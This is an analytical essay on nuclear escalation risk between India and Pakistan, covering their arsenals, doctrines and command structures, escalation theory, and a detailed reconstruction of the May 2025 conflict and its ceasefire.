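# Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Escalation in South Asia: Cyber Operations, Space Systems and Military AI

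## How nuclear crises between India and Pakistan work

India and Pakistan have disputed Kashmir, a Himalayan region on their common border, since British rule ended in 1947. Each claims all of it and governs part of it, and the Line of Control, a military boundary, separates the two parts. They fought over the region in 1947–48 and 1965. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and have since had a serious crisis every few years, usually after a militant attack in India that India blamed on Pakistan and Pakistan denied responsibility for. None of these crises has led to nuclear use. The most violent, in May 2025, involved four days of missile, drone and air attacks.

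Cyber operations, military satellites and artificial intelligence (AI) also played a part in that fighting. Analysts worry mainly about how these technologies affect a government's ability to manage a nuclear crisis, rather than about their destructive power. In such a crisis, a government has to judge what the other side is doing, sometimes within minutes, and then get orders to its own forces. Technology that speeds up attacks, hides who made them or interferes with communications makes this harder, while earlier or clearer warning can make it easier. How much these effects matter depends on the weapons, doctrines and habits already in place.

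### Arsenals and distances

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that India had about 190 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. China, India's other nuclear-armed rival, had about 620. All three numbers are outsiders' estimates, and neither India nor Pakistan publishes a count. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) write that they have less confidence in their figures for Pakistan than in those for most other nuclear-armed states. They think Pakistan could reach around 200 warheads by the late 2020s.

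| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads, January 2026 | About 190 | About 170 |
| Aircraft with a probable nuclear role | 48 (Jaguar, Mirage 2000) | 36 (Mirage III and V) |
| Land-based missile launchers | 88, with ranges from 250 km (Prithvi-II) to over 5,000 km (Agni-V) | 126, with ranges from 70 km (Nasr) to 2,000 km (Shaheen-II) |
| Weapons at sea | Perhaps 12 warheads on one submarine, on occasional patrols | None in service; a submarine-launched cruise missile is in development |
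| Warheads in peacetime | Mostly apart from launchers, but some may now sit on missiles | In separate storage |

The last row matters more than it may seem to. A Pakistani weapons official, Samar Mubarik Mund, said in 2013 that each warhead was stored in three or four parts at as many locations, to be assembled "only at the eleventh hour". If that still holds, launching one by mistake is difficult, and preparing for a real launch takes time and movement that an opponent might notice. India long followed a similar practice. It has since begun keeping missiles sealed in canisters and sending a submarine on patrol, and Kristensen and Korda take both steps as signs that it may be mating some warheads with their launchers in peacetime. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) had already described this "pre-mating" as a way to make the arsenal readier for use. A readier arsenal is harder to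 destroy on the ground, but it also removes some of the delay that guards against a hasty launch.

The short distance between India and Pakistan provides little other delay. Missiles and drones fired across the border can reach their targets in minutes, according to the Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*, whereas an intercontinental missile between the United States and the Soviet Union would have flown for about half an hour. Pakistan may keep four or five of its missile garrisons along the Indian border because the missiles there have short ranges. The Ghaznavi, for example, has a range of 290 km and cannot reach Delhi from anywhere in Pakistan. India can easily attack forces this close to the border, so a commander who fears losing them has a reason to want early permission to fire. In the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta*, written days after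 the May 2025 ceasefire, the Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar argued that this "compressed geography" leaves almost no room to contain a war once either side has crossed the other's thresholds.

### What each side says it would do

India's declared policy is no first use. According to NE Herald, an Indian news site, this means India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. The official doctrine, which the Indian government published in January 2003, makes an exception that lets India keep the option of nuclear retaliation after a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces. In the same document, India promises that its retaliation for a nuclear first strike will be "massive".

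Pakistani planners have never much trusted India's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and Indian politicians have given them reason to doubt it. In August 2019 India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the policy's future would depend on circumstances, though no government has changed its text.

Pakistan makes no such promise. It avoided a clear statement either way for years, until Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who used to run the country's nuclear planning and now advises its nuclear command body, told a seminar in May 2024 that "Pakistan does not have a No First Use policy". Under its policy of full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan keeps nuclear options against threats at every level, including a large conventional attack by India's bigger army. Kidwai described this in 2023 as a full range of weapons (strategic, operational and tactical), explosive yields and targets, with missiles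 able to strike at any distance from "zero meters" to 2,750 km. The Shaheen-III, the missile with the longest range, is still in development.

The tactical end of that range is the controversial one. The Nasr missile has a range of about 70 km, too short to reach strategic targets in India, and is evidently meant to hit Indian troops who have invaded Pakistan. Kidwai has said that Pakistan built it in response to "Cold Start", a plan that Pakistani officials attribute to the Indian army for quick attacks across the border, shallow enough to stay below Pakistan's nuclear threshold. Pakistan deliberately leaves that threshold unclear. In 2016 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, came close to setting it very low when he said Pakistan would not hesitate to use tactical weapons "if anyone steps on our soil". Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States has feared that such weapons make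 nuclear use more likely in a war with India.

If Pakistan fired one Nasr at an Indian armoured column on Pakistani soil, India's doctrine would call for massive retaliation, because the column counts as "Indian forces anywhere". India would presumably strike Pakistani cities or forces across the country, and Kidwai has promised that Pakistan's "counter-massive retaliation" would be at least as severe. Pakistan's posture works only if India believes Pakistan would fire the Nasr despite this. For India's posture to work, Pakistan must believe that India would respond to the loss of some tanks by destroying much of Pakistan, and accept the retaliation that followed. Each government has reason to suspect that the other is bluffing, and neither suspicion has been tested.

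### Who controls the weapons

In India, civilians decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The prime minister chairs the Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, the only body that can authorise their use. The national security adviser chairs a second council, which advises the first and carries out its orders.

Pakistan's equivalent, the National Command Authority, is also chaired by the prime minister and includes ministers and senior officers. Its military-run Strategic Plans Division holds day-to-day power. The division plans operations, controls the movement of all nuclear forces and passes on any order to use them.

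Pakistan has recently rebuilt the military side of this system. The 27th constitutional amendment, of November 2025, abolished the post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff and created two new ones. The army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, became the first Chief of Defence Forces, ranking above the heads of the navy and air force. The other new post, Commander of the National Strategic Command, must go to an army general. The prime minister appoints this officer for three years on Munir's recommendation, and no court may review the choice (The Gazette of Pakistan, 2025). General Aamer Raza got the post on 24 July 2026 (The Express Tribune, *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank*, 2026). In August parliament amended the nuclear command law to match, making both officers members of the National Command Authority (Abbasi, *Pakistan parliament approves bill reshaping military command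 structure*).

Observers disagree about how much control this gives Munir. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) describes him as having full command over the Strategic Plans Division. The Wire, an Indian news site, goes further, calling Pakistan's nuclear authority fully centralised in one man. A commentary in Asia Times argues that the top of the system remains civilian and that the new posts are "organizational housekeeping". The commentary is formally right, because the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. But the prime minister now depends on one officer for both senior military advice and the choice of strategic commander, and seems unlikely to overrule that officer during a war.

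### The crises before 2025

The five main crises between the 1998 tests and 2025 are a small sample, but Indian and Pakistani planners argue from them constantly.

| Crisis | Trigger | Highest level of force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, Kargil | Pakistani troops occupied heights on India's side of the Line of Control | A limited war with infantry, artillery and Indian air strikes | Pakistan withdrew under American pressure |
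| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Both armies mobilised along the border; no invasion | American diplomacy, then a stand-down |
| 2008, Mumbai | Gunmen attacked hotels, a railway station and other sites in Mumbai | No Indian military response | American diplomacy; India relied on diplomatic pressure |
| 2016, Uri | Militants attacked an Indian army camp in Kashmir | India announced "surgical strikes" by troops across the Line of Control; Pakistan denied that any took place | Pakistan did not retaliate |
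| 2019, Pulwama and Balakot | A suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary personnel | India bombed a site near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory; Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft and captured its pilot | Pakistan returned the pilot; the United States played a smaller part |

India's responses to militant attacks became more forceful over time. It mobilised but did not attack in 2002, took no military action in 2008, sent soldiers a short way across the Line of Control in 2016 and bombed Pakistan proper in 2019. Pakistan responded to the 2019 bombing with its own air operation, and both governments then stopped.

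Pakistan also sent nuclear signals during that crisis. It convened its National Command Authority, and a senior official told India, "I hope you know what the [National Command Authority] means", before adding that a surprise was coming. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that the two countries had come "close" to a "nuclear conflagration". Pompeo was describing his own diplomacy, which gave him a reason to exaggerate, but his account does show that outsiders took the signals seriously.

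The Stimson Center credits the United States with a major role in ending the first three crises and a lesser one in 2019. It also notes that governments may take greater risks when they expect a third party to step in.

### The stability-instability paradox

India and Pakistan fight each other even though both have nuclear weapons, which many scholars early in the nuclear age thought two nuclear-armed states would not dare to do. The usual explanation is the stability-instability paradox. If both governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can use more violence below that level because it believes the fighting will stay limited.

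India and Pakistan each accuse the other of exploiting the room for conflict below the nuclear threshold. Indian officials say Pakistan uses its nuclear weapons to protect militant groups, knowing that India cannot respond with its full strength. Pakistan denies sponsoring the attacks and says India uses them as a pretext for limited war. In *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, a study for the British American Security Information Council, McClafferty (2026) treats the two sides' opposing accounts of the crisis as part of a much older debate about whether the two countries can use limited conventional force against each other without setting off nuclear escalation. Indian policy since 2016 has been based on the assumption that this is possible.

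Pakistani strategists object to the paradox as a description of their posture. They argue that Pakistan built tactical weapons to make even small wars too dangerous to begin, rather than to make them safe. In 2015, Kidwai said that Pakistan had expected India to attack with eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 troops, within two to four days of a decision, and that weapons such as the Nasr had "blocked the avenues for serious military operations by the other side".

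The record partly supports this claim. India has not sent an army across the international border since 1971. But it also held back in 2002, nine years before Pakistan first tested the Nasr, so Pakistan's larger nuclear weapons, American pressure or the slowness of India's mobilisation may explain the restraint. The Nasr was also in service when India carried out its air strike in 2019 and its far larger attacks in May 2025. At most, the missile has deterred a ground invasion. India could still attack with aircraft, cruise missiles and drones, without sending in brigades that a Nasr could hit.

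### Three kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one side considers important. It distinguishes three ways this happens, and McClafferty applies the same scheme to South Asia.

In deliberate escalation, a government intentionally crosses a threshold to gain an advantage or to persuade its opponent that retaliating would leave the opponent worse off. India's decision to bomb beyond Kashmir in 2019 is an example. Threats of punishment can deter such escalation because the government is weighing what it could gain and lose.

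Inadvertent escalation also begins with an intended act, but the government responsible misjudges how the other side will see it. A military exercise may look like the start of an invasion. A hacker sent to gather intelligence from a military network may appear to be preparing to disable it. Knowing what the opponent would treat as escalation helps prevent such mistakes, whereas threats do not, because the government does not believe it is crossing a line.

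Accidental escalation results from something nobody intended, such as a technical failure, a misidentified target or a breakdown in the chain of command. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan because of a maintenance error. Pakistan protested but did not fire back, and the incident did not escalate. Reliable equipment and sound procedures are the main protection against such accidents.

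The categories describe what the acting side intended, which the side under attack cannot observe. If the 2022 missile had landed on an air base during the 2025 fighting, Pakistani officers would have had to guess which of the three categories applied, and they would naturally have guessed that the launch was deliberate.

### Four models of a nuclear crisis

In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald proposed that nuclear crises differ in two ways: how strong each side's incentives are to use nuclear weapons first, and how controllable the crisis is. A large gap between the arsenals strengthens the incentives for first use, because the stronger side may hope to destroy most of the other's weapons to limit damage to itself, while the weaker side may feel it must use its weapons or lose them. Options for limited nuclear use can also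 strengthen these incentives. Controllability is leaders' ability to manage and limit escalation as a crisis intensifies. It is high when command and control is reliable, decisions are centralised, each side reads the other's signals correctly and there is enough warning time. Combining the two dimensions gives four models of nuclear crisis.

| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders cannot fully control escalation |
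|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives for first use | **Staircase** | **Firestorm** |
| Weak incentives for first use | **Stability-instability** | **Brinkmanship** |

In a staircase crisis, leaders escalate or de-escalate by deliberate steps, which may include nuclear use. In a brinkmanship crisis, no sane leader would choose nuclear war, but events may lead to one anyway. Each side tries to frighten the other by letting the shared danger grow, and the side more willing to bear it tends to win. The stability-instability model describes the same situation as the paradox of that name, with the lowest nuclear risk of the four models but more frequent conventional violence. In a firestorm crisis, leaders have reasons to strike first and may also lose control of events.

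New technology can move a crisis from one cell to another. Sensors and accurate missiles that let one side find and destroy the other's launchers would give both sides stronger incentives to use nuclear weapons first. A cyber attack that cut or corrupted military communications would make a crisis harder to control, while satellites that gave leaders a more accurate picture of events would make it easier to control.

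India and Pakistan do not fit neatly into any one cell of Bell and Macdonald's typology. Their arsenals are close in size, so neither can expect to disarm the other by numbers alone, which points to weak incentives for first use. But Pakistan has the limited nuclear options that Bell and Macdonald associate with strong incentives, and its army may one day consider using them while losing a war. The evidence on controllability is just as mixed. Pakistan's new command structure concentrates decisions in very few hands, which makes a crisis more controllable on Bell and Macdonald's measure, provided those few people stay in contact with their forces and receive accurate reports. The short missile flight times make a crisis much less controllable.

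Bell and Macdonald also allow that leaders may misjudge both dimensions. McClafferty builds on this point using 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. She concludes that each side in May 2025 saw escalation as controllable and first use as unattractive, and that this belief encouraged both to take larger conventional risks. The interviews are good evidence of what the two policy communities believe, but they cannot establish that the belief was correct, and the interviewees already knew that the crisis had ended without nuclear use.

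### Entanglement

One reason to doubt that belief is entanglement. Each country's nuclear and conventional forces share systems, sites or missiles, so an attack on one force may look like an attack on the other. Kristensen and Korda describe how this confuses both sides. An attacker who wants to destroy missiles or aircraft in a conventional war may be destroying part of the enemy's nuclear force. If an incoming missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the defender cannot tell which one is on board.

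Nuclear and conventional forces overlap extensively in both countries. Kristensen and colleagues believe that all of Pakistan's nuclear launchers can also fire conventional weapons, and several of India's missile types and its nuclear-capable aircraft can also be used for both. Masroor air base, near Karachi, houses three squadrons of the Mirage fighter-bombers most likely to deliver Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and there may be a nuclear storage site 5 km away. The F-16 base at Sargodha, which may have a nuclear role, lies 10 km from a weapons storage complex with underground tunnels. In a conventional war, India would have reason to crater the runways at both bases to win control of the air. Pakistani commanders would then have to decide whether the damage was the first stage of counterforce, an attempt to destroy their nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India struck air and missile bases to which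 Kristensen and Korda attribute nuclear missions, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

Governments have reasons to accept the risk. A missile that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead costs less than two separate missiles, and an opponent who is unsure which bases are nuclear may not attack any of them. Pakistan's practice of storing warheads apart from launchers also reduces the danger. A conventional strike on a launcher would probably not destroy a warhead, and an Indian analyst who sees no sign of warheads leaving storage has grounds to assume that an incoming missile is conventional. The analyst can rely on this only if India is watching the right places and correctly interprets what it sees in the few minutes available.

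### China and the limits of restraint

China makes it hard for India and Pakistan to agree on obvious remedies such as fewer missiles, lower readiness, and clearer separation of nuclear and conventional forces. Much of what India has built over the past decade appears to Kristensen and Korda to be aimed at China, including the Agni-V, which has a range of over 5,000 km and carries up to three warheads. China's stockpile is more than three times India's and growing, and any ceiling India accepted with Pakistan would also limit India's forces against China, which would have promised nothing. Pakistan has to plan against what India's forces could do, whatever their intended target. It is developing its own multiple-warhead missile, the Ababeel, which it says will get past the region's growing missile defences. Kidwai has said that the Shaheen-III needs its 2,750 km range to reach India's Andaman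 and Nicobar Islands, in the eastern Indian Ocean, where India might otherwise keep weapons out of reach. China also helps to arm Pakistan, as co-producer of the JF-17 fighter and reportedly as the supplier of the Shaheen-III's launch vehicle. So a step India takes to balance China can become a new threat to Pakistan, and Pakistan's response, built partly with Chinese help, gives India another reason to refuse limits.

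## What happened in May 2025

Like most earlier crises, the May 2025 conflict began with an attack by gunmen in India. On 22 April, they killed 26 people at a tourist meadow near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many witnesses said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed responsibility and later retracted the claim. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it, called the killings a false flag operation meant to justify Indian military action, and offered to take part in a joint investigation. India refused. Some former Indian officials told McClafferty that their distrust of joint investigations went back to the 2008 Mumbai attack, after which, by India's account, Pakistan received evidence and did little with it.

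The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), a careful independent account of the conflict published 18 days after the ceasefire, separates each government's claims from what photographs, debris and satellite images support. India had released little evidence linking Pakistan to the Resistance Front, but most foreign governments accepted India's accusation because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militant groups.

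### From Pahalgam to the first strikes

On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a 1960 agreement that divides the rivers of the Indus basin between India and Pakistan. The treaty had remained in force through every earlier crisis. Pakistan closed its airspace to Indian aircraft, stopped trade and warned that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war.

India's leaders chose a military response at a meeting on 29 April. General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff until May 2026, described it in a lecture that August. Prime Minister Narendra Modi let the commanders choose the timing but told them the operation must not fail and must produce evidence of the strikes, according to The Pioneer's *Modi told forces to ‘teach Pakistan a big lesson’ after Pahalgam attack* (2026). The commanders had planned to use drones, guided artillery and loitering munitions, which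 circle in search of a target and then dive into it. Chauhan said that staying in the lower airspace would have kept the threshold of conflict low. But Modi wanted a bigger operation, and Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, insisted on adding Bahawalpur, the headquarters of the militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed. Drones could not reach it, so the air force had to take part.

India struck nine sites shortly after 1 am on 7 May. Five were in Pakistan-administered Kashmir and four in Pakistan's Punjab province. The Punjab sites included Bahawalpur and Muridke, which are deeper in the province than India had struck since 1971. India hit no military targets that night. It says it told Pakistan, over the hotline between the two armies' directors general of military operations (DGMOs), that it would stop there if Pakistan did not escalate. Pakistan said the strikes killed 40 civilians, 15 of them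 children. India said they killed more than 100 terrorists. The Stimson Center considers India's figure unlikely, since Pakistan had two weeks' warning and had been clearing people out of likely targets.

Pakistan's air force responded within hours and says it shot down six Indian jets. Independent evidence supports up to four losses. The Washington Post found three crash sites in India and identified two of the aircraft as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, types that Pakistan did not operate. India at first neither confirmed nor denied any loss. Open's *Gen Chauhan established the credibility of Operation Sindoor* recounts that on 31 May Chauhan spoke of "tactical mistakes" and said the air force had corrected them before resuming operations two days later.

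India's effort to limit the crisis may have contributed to the losses. The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff’s porous account of Operation Sindoor*, journalist Sushant Singh's critique of Chauhan's lecture, cites an Indian naval attaché who said that politicians had barred the air force from hitting military targets. Pakistan's air defences were therefore intact when the Indian jets attacked. Chauhan, however, says pilots were free to strike anything that got in their way. If the attaché is right, the restraint meant to reassure Pakistan led to the loss of Indian aircraft and gave India's air force a reason to attack air defences next.

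### The drone exchanges

India says Pakistan attacked 15 places in western and northern India with drones and missiles on the night of 7 May. Pakistan denied launching any such attack before the last night of the conflict. The Stimson Center finds India's account much better supported, citing videos of Indian air defences firing, eyewitnesses and debris. It agrees with India that the attacks did little damage.

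On the morning of 8 May India attacked Pakistani air defence radars with Israeli-made Harpy and Harop loitering munitions. It called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity" and said it had disabled a radar at Lahore. Pakistan acknowledged four injured soldiers and partial damage to equipment. The following night Pakistan appears to have attacked again, and India says it destroyed another radar in reply.

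India believed its retaliation was proportionate. Pakistanis who accepted their government's denial saw an unprovoked second attack, and the military's spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Even Pakistanis who doubted the denial could object that India had answered raids on smaller cities by striking at Pakistan's two largest, Lahore and Karachi. This was inadvertent escalation on a small scale, because India struck deliberately but much of the Pakistani public did not see the strike as the limited reply India intended. Each radar India destroyed also made a larger air attack easier, which gave Pakistani commanders a military reason to distrust India's assurances.

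Meanwhile, the two armies fought along the Line of Control with small arms, mortars and artillery. More than 50 people died there, possibly most of those killed in the conflict. The total death toll appears to have been under 200.

### The hours of 9 and 10 May

On 8 May the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he phoned Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. CNN reported that alarming intelligence had prompted the change. The Wall Street Journal later reported, in an article McClafferty cites, that the intelligence suggested India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which it developed with Russia, and that officials feared nuclear escalation.

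That explanation is incomplete. Debris found in Pakistan indicates that India had already fired BrahMos missiles on 7 May, so one more launch does not obviously explain the alarm. The Stimson Center, writing before the Journal's report, suggested that American agencies might have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Neither has been publicly confirmed. Vance called Modi several hours before the strike on Nur Khan air base, so American concern began before that strike, contrary to what some accounts imply.

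The times below are Pakistani; India is half an hour ahead.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 9:00 pm | Vance calls Modi |
| About 11:30 pm | Indian air defences intercept a suspected Pakistani Fatah-II ballistic missile near Sirsa, about 130 km inside India |
| 10 May, from 1:10 am | By India's account, Pakistan fires high-speed missiles at air bases in Indian Punjab |
| 2:00–2:30 am | India strikes Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad |
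| 7:30 am | Reuters reports, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority |
| About 8:00 am | The United States publishes a summary of a call between Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
| 8:45 am | Pakistan's director general of military operations rings his Indian counterpart, who does not answer |
| About 9:30 am | By Chauhan's account, he approves an air strike on Sargodha |
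| By 10:30 am | Pakistan's defence minister says no meeting of the National Command Authority is scheduled |
| About 11:00 am | The United States publishes a summary of Rubio's call to India's external affairs minister |
| About 11:30 am | Pakistan repeats its request for hotline talks through its mission in New Delhi |
| 12:45 pm | The two directors general speak |
| 3:00 pm | They speak again and agree a ceasefire from 4:30 pm |
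| 4:55 pm | President Donald Trump announces the ceasefire |
| 5:30 pm | India announces it without mentioning the United States |

It is unclear who escalated first that night. India says it was responding to Pakistani attacks, and the interception near Sirsa is consistent with this. Pakistan presents Operation Bunyanum Marsoos as a response to Indian attacks. McClafferty dates the first Indian strikes to 1:10 am, the same minute at which India says Pakistan's missile attacks began. Soon afterwards, Pakistan's military spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that fell on Indian soil. There is no evidence for this. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile launches, or may have misread real signs of an Indian attack. It doubts that either side could have known "whose turn it was".

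India struck at least 11 sites. Three of them, at Chunian, Arifwala and Pasrur, were radar sites, though many accounts call all of them air bases. Commercial satellite images confirm attacks on most of the air bases. They show cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan and damaged hangars at Sukkur, Bholari and Jacobabad. When the Stimson Center wrote, no such images had confirmed the strikes on the radar sites or Rafiqui air base. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher at the Middlebury Institute, judged that the bases had suffered some damage but could still operate.

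Pakistan used Fatah ballistic missiles and Turkish-made Yiha-III attack drones, and claimed major damage at 15 Indian air bases. India admitted limited damage at four sites. The Stimson Center found no images showing meaningful damage at any of them. The drones' warheads are small enough to leave little damage visible from space, but missile damage would be easier to see, so most of the missiles probably missed or were shot down.

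### The strike on Nur Khan

Nur Khan air base is part of a large military cantonment that also houses the Strategic Plans Division, which runs Pakistan's nuclear forces day to day. The division's offices are more than a kilometre from the base.

A former Indian officer told McClafferty that the strike's location was "in a sense a message" that India could reach anywhere in Pakistan. At a briefing the day after the strike, an Indian air marshal paused after naming the base to remind the audience that "Chaklala is Islamabad", referring to the area around the base. Other former Indian officers insisted that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities. The former officers' accounts are compatible, because India could have wanted Pakistan's leaders to feel exposed without meaning to threaten their control of nuclear weapons.

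Pakistani commanders could have concluded from a missile landing a kilometre from their nuclear headquarters that the next one could hit it. A government that expects to lose its command system has a reason to act while it still can. McClafferty calls this the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis. The Stimson Center is less alarmed, arguing that striking near nuclear facilities differs from trying to strike them and that India remained "several doors away" from the nuclear door. It also says there is too little evidence to tell how Pakistan interpreted the signal. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried about attacks on their command system, but those reports come only from the Indian side.

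### The National Command Authority meeting

Pakistan's most visible nuclear signal was the military's announcement of a National Command Authority meeting. About three hours later, the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said none was planned. In 2019, by contrast, Pakistan had convened the Authority.

The Stimson Center thinks Pakistan's leaders probably wanted more time to arrange a ceasefire. The announcement may also have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, although the public timeline does not show which came first. Dhruva Jaishankar, in *Three Ways in Which the 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis Was Different*, expresses a common Indian suspicion that Pakistan exaggerates nuclear danger to bring in outside mediators. Rabia Akhtar, writing in The Wire, sees the cancelled meeting as part of a pattern of muted nuclear signalling and thinks both governments had found enough conventional options to do without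 nuclear threats.

A meeting is a poor measure of nuclear readiness, because weapons can be made readier without any public signal. If American agencies did detect changes in Pakistan's nuclear forces before Vance's call, those changes happened without an announced meeting.

### The American role

Pakistan thanked Washington for helping to broker the ceasefire. India says the two militaries settled it themselves after Pakistan asked. Trump announced it as the result of American mediation and later said that offers of trade had helped, which India denies. Rubio said the two sides would begin talks on "a broad set of issues at a neutral site", but India quickly denied having agreed to this.

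The order of events partly supports each version. Rubio appears to have secured Pakistan's agreement to seek a ceasefire during the call with Munir or soon afterwards, and Pakistan's officer rang the hotline within the hour. Rubio then reportedly told India that Pakistan was willing to stop fighting, and India's external affairs minister answered that any proposal had to come through the military channel. The United States therefore helped persuade Pakistan to call, and two officers agreed the ceasefire by phone. Saudi Arabia, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates were also talking to both governments, as Jaishankar points out, but the Stimson Center judges that none was as effective as the United States.

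The hotline worked better than in some earlier crises, when neither side used it because each feared deception. But it could not produce a ceasefire before political leaders wanted one, as many of McClafferty's interviewees stressed. India's official explanation for the missed call at 8:45 am is that its officer was in a meeting, though Chauhan has since given a different impression.

### What the interviews add

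McClafferty checked what her 30 interviewees said against official statements and press reports. Her main finding is that the escalation was mostly deliberate. India chose to strike inside Punjab, suspend the water treaty and attack air bases. Pakistan chose to fire missiles and drones at Indian military sites. Both sides directly attacked each other's military infrastructure across the international border, which they had not done in earlier crises.

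The study is less clear about nuclear incentives. McClafferty reports a "critical divergence" between Indian and Pakistani interviewees over how weak the incentives for first nuclear use were, but elsewhere writes that both sides saw them as low. She gives no figures for either group. Perhaps the Pakistanis agreed that nuclear use had been unattractive in May 2025 but not that it always would be. Any who wanted India to believe that even a small war could go nuclear also had a reason not to tell a foreign researcher that the incentives were weak.

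McClafferty concludes that accidental and inadvertent escalation remained risks but did not occur. Drones and aircraft were operating close to the border, where one malfunction could have looked like an attack, and eleven interviewees warned that a technical incident could make such a fast-moving crisis uncontrollable. McClafferty's example is India's accidental missile launch of 2022, which happened in peacetime. Five months after the study appeared, Chauhan described a possible wartime case.

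### Chauhan's account

Many reports link Kirana Hills, about 10 km north of Sargodha, to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. In May 2025 rumours spread that India had bombed the area, which the Indian Air Force denied. The Stimson Center found little behind the rumours except false reports of radiation leaks and unverified video. In the August 2026 lecture, which Brut's *Operation Sindoor* quotes at length, Chauhan said India had sent many loitering munitions to search for radars around Sargodha. He said that one that found no target would eventually come down, and "it must have come and hit one of those hills".

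Chauhan offered a likely explanation for smoke seen in Pakistani footage but did not confirm an impact, though Singh in The Caravan treats the strike as established. Dhruv Katoch, a retired Indian general, says in Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026) that the hills were hit "very, very accurately" and that the United States became active only afterwards. His claim about the timing of US involvement is hard to reconcile with Vance's call on the evening of 9 May, unless the munition fell before the main strikes.

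If Chauhan is right that nobody aimed at the hills, the impact was an accident. Pakistan either did not treat it as an attack on its arsenal or decided not to respond as if it were one. V.P. Malik, a former Indian army chief, accepts Chauhan's explanation but warns that escalation may be harder to control in future, according to Business Today's *'Kirana Hills strike was inadvertent'* (2026).

Business Today's *'We had not even executed half of our plans'* (2026) reports Chauhan as saying that India had carried out less than half of its plans when Pakistan asked for a ceasefire, and that more waves of strikes were ready. One of India's principles, he said in the lecture, was to deliver "the last strike". When Pakistan called, the air force chief asked whether to go ahead with an attack on Sargodha. Chauhan said yes and requested two more targets. One was Skardu, in the far north, but bad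 weather led the air force to attack Bholari instead. On this account, India was bombing an air base close to a suspected nuclear storage site while Pakistan waited for an answer on the hotline.

Pakistan's reason for calling is less certain, because Chauhan has given two different explanations. In June 2025 he said Pakistan had realised it would lose more by continuing, according to Shaikh's *'48 hours to break India'*. In August 2026 he said Pakistan sought a ceasefire because it believed its strikes had succeeded, as reported in Hindustan Times' *'Pakistan asked for ceasefire, we kept them waiting'* (2026). He added that two days after the ceasefire Pakistan was still looking for satellite images of the damage, and that it found no evidence because it had hit nothing.

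The later version has some independent support. The Stimson Center had argued in 2025 that Munir and Rubio spoke before Pakistan could have assessed most of the damage, and that Pakistan's military may have felt it had done enough to restore deterrence. Pakistan's public position, set out in May 2025, is that "effective counterstrikes" restored its deterrent and that it then showed restraint. It does not accept that the strikes failed, but its account and Chauhan's agree that Pakistan believed it had hit back successfully when it stopped fighting.

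This makes the ending look more fragile. If Pakistan had known by dawn how little damage its missiles had done, it might have felt obliged to fire again, and India had further strikes planned. Not knowing may have helped Pakistan to stop, although better information usually makes a crisis easier to manage.

### Two lessons, and how well they hold

India's government concluded that it can fight a limited war despite the risk of nuclear escalation. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike terrorist bases wherever they were. The Carnegie Endowment's *Military Lessons from Operation Sindoor* (2025) quotes Chauhan's argument that August that precision strikes allow short conflicts to achieve political goals with little collateral damage. Chauhan had earlier said that both sides acted rationally during the fighting and asked why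 anyone should expect them to be irrational about nuclear weapons.

Much of the record supports the Indian view. There is no evidence that either side sent crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, India kept its army from threatening an invasion, and both governments stopped after four days. Akhtar, from Pakistan, also believes the nuclear threshold remains high and leaves plenty of room for conventional fighting. But rational decisions don't prevent accidents, such as a drone running out of fuel and crashing in the wrong place. India also left more than half its plans unused, so May 2025 provides little evidence of how far it could have gone or how Pakistan would have responded to further waves of attacks.

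Pakistan concluded that its deterrent kept India from achieving its aims. That is wrong if India's aim was to punish, since India hit the nine sites it chose and then air bases across the country. Pakistan has a better case if India wanted the freedom to strike with few losses, because Pakistan's air force shot down several Indian jets on the first night. Nuclear deterrence may also explain why India launched no ground offensive into Pakistan, although there is no public evidence that India wanted one. India's larger purpose was to discourage militant attacks, and four days of fighting could not show whether the strikes will do that.

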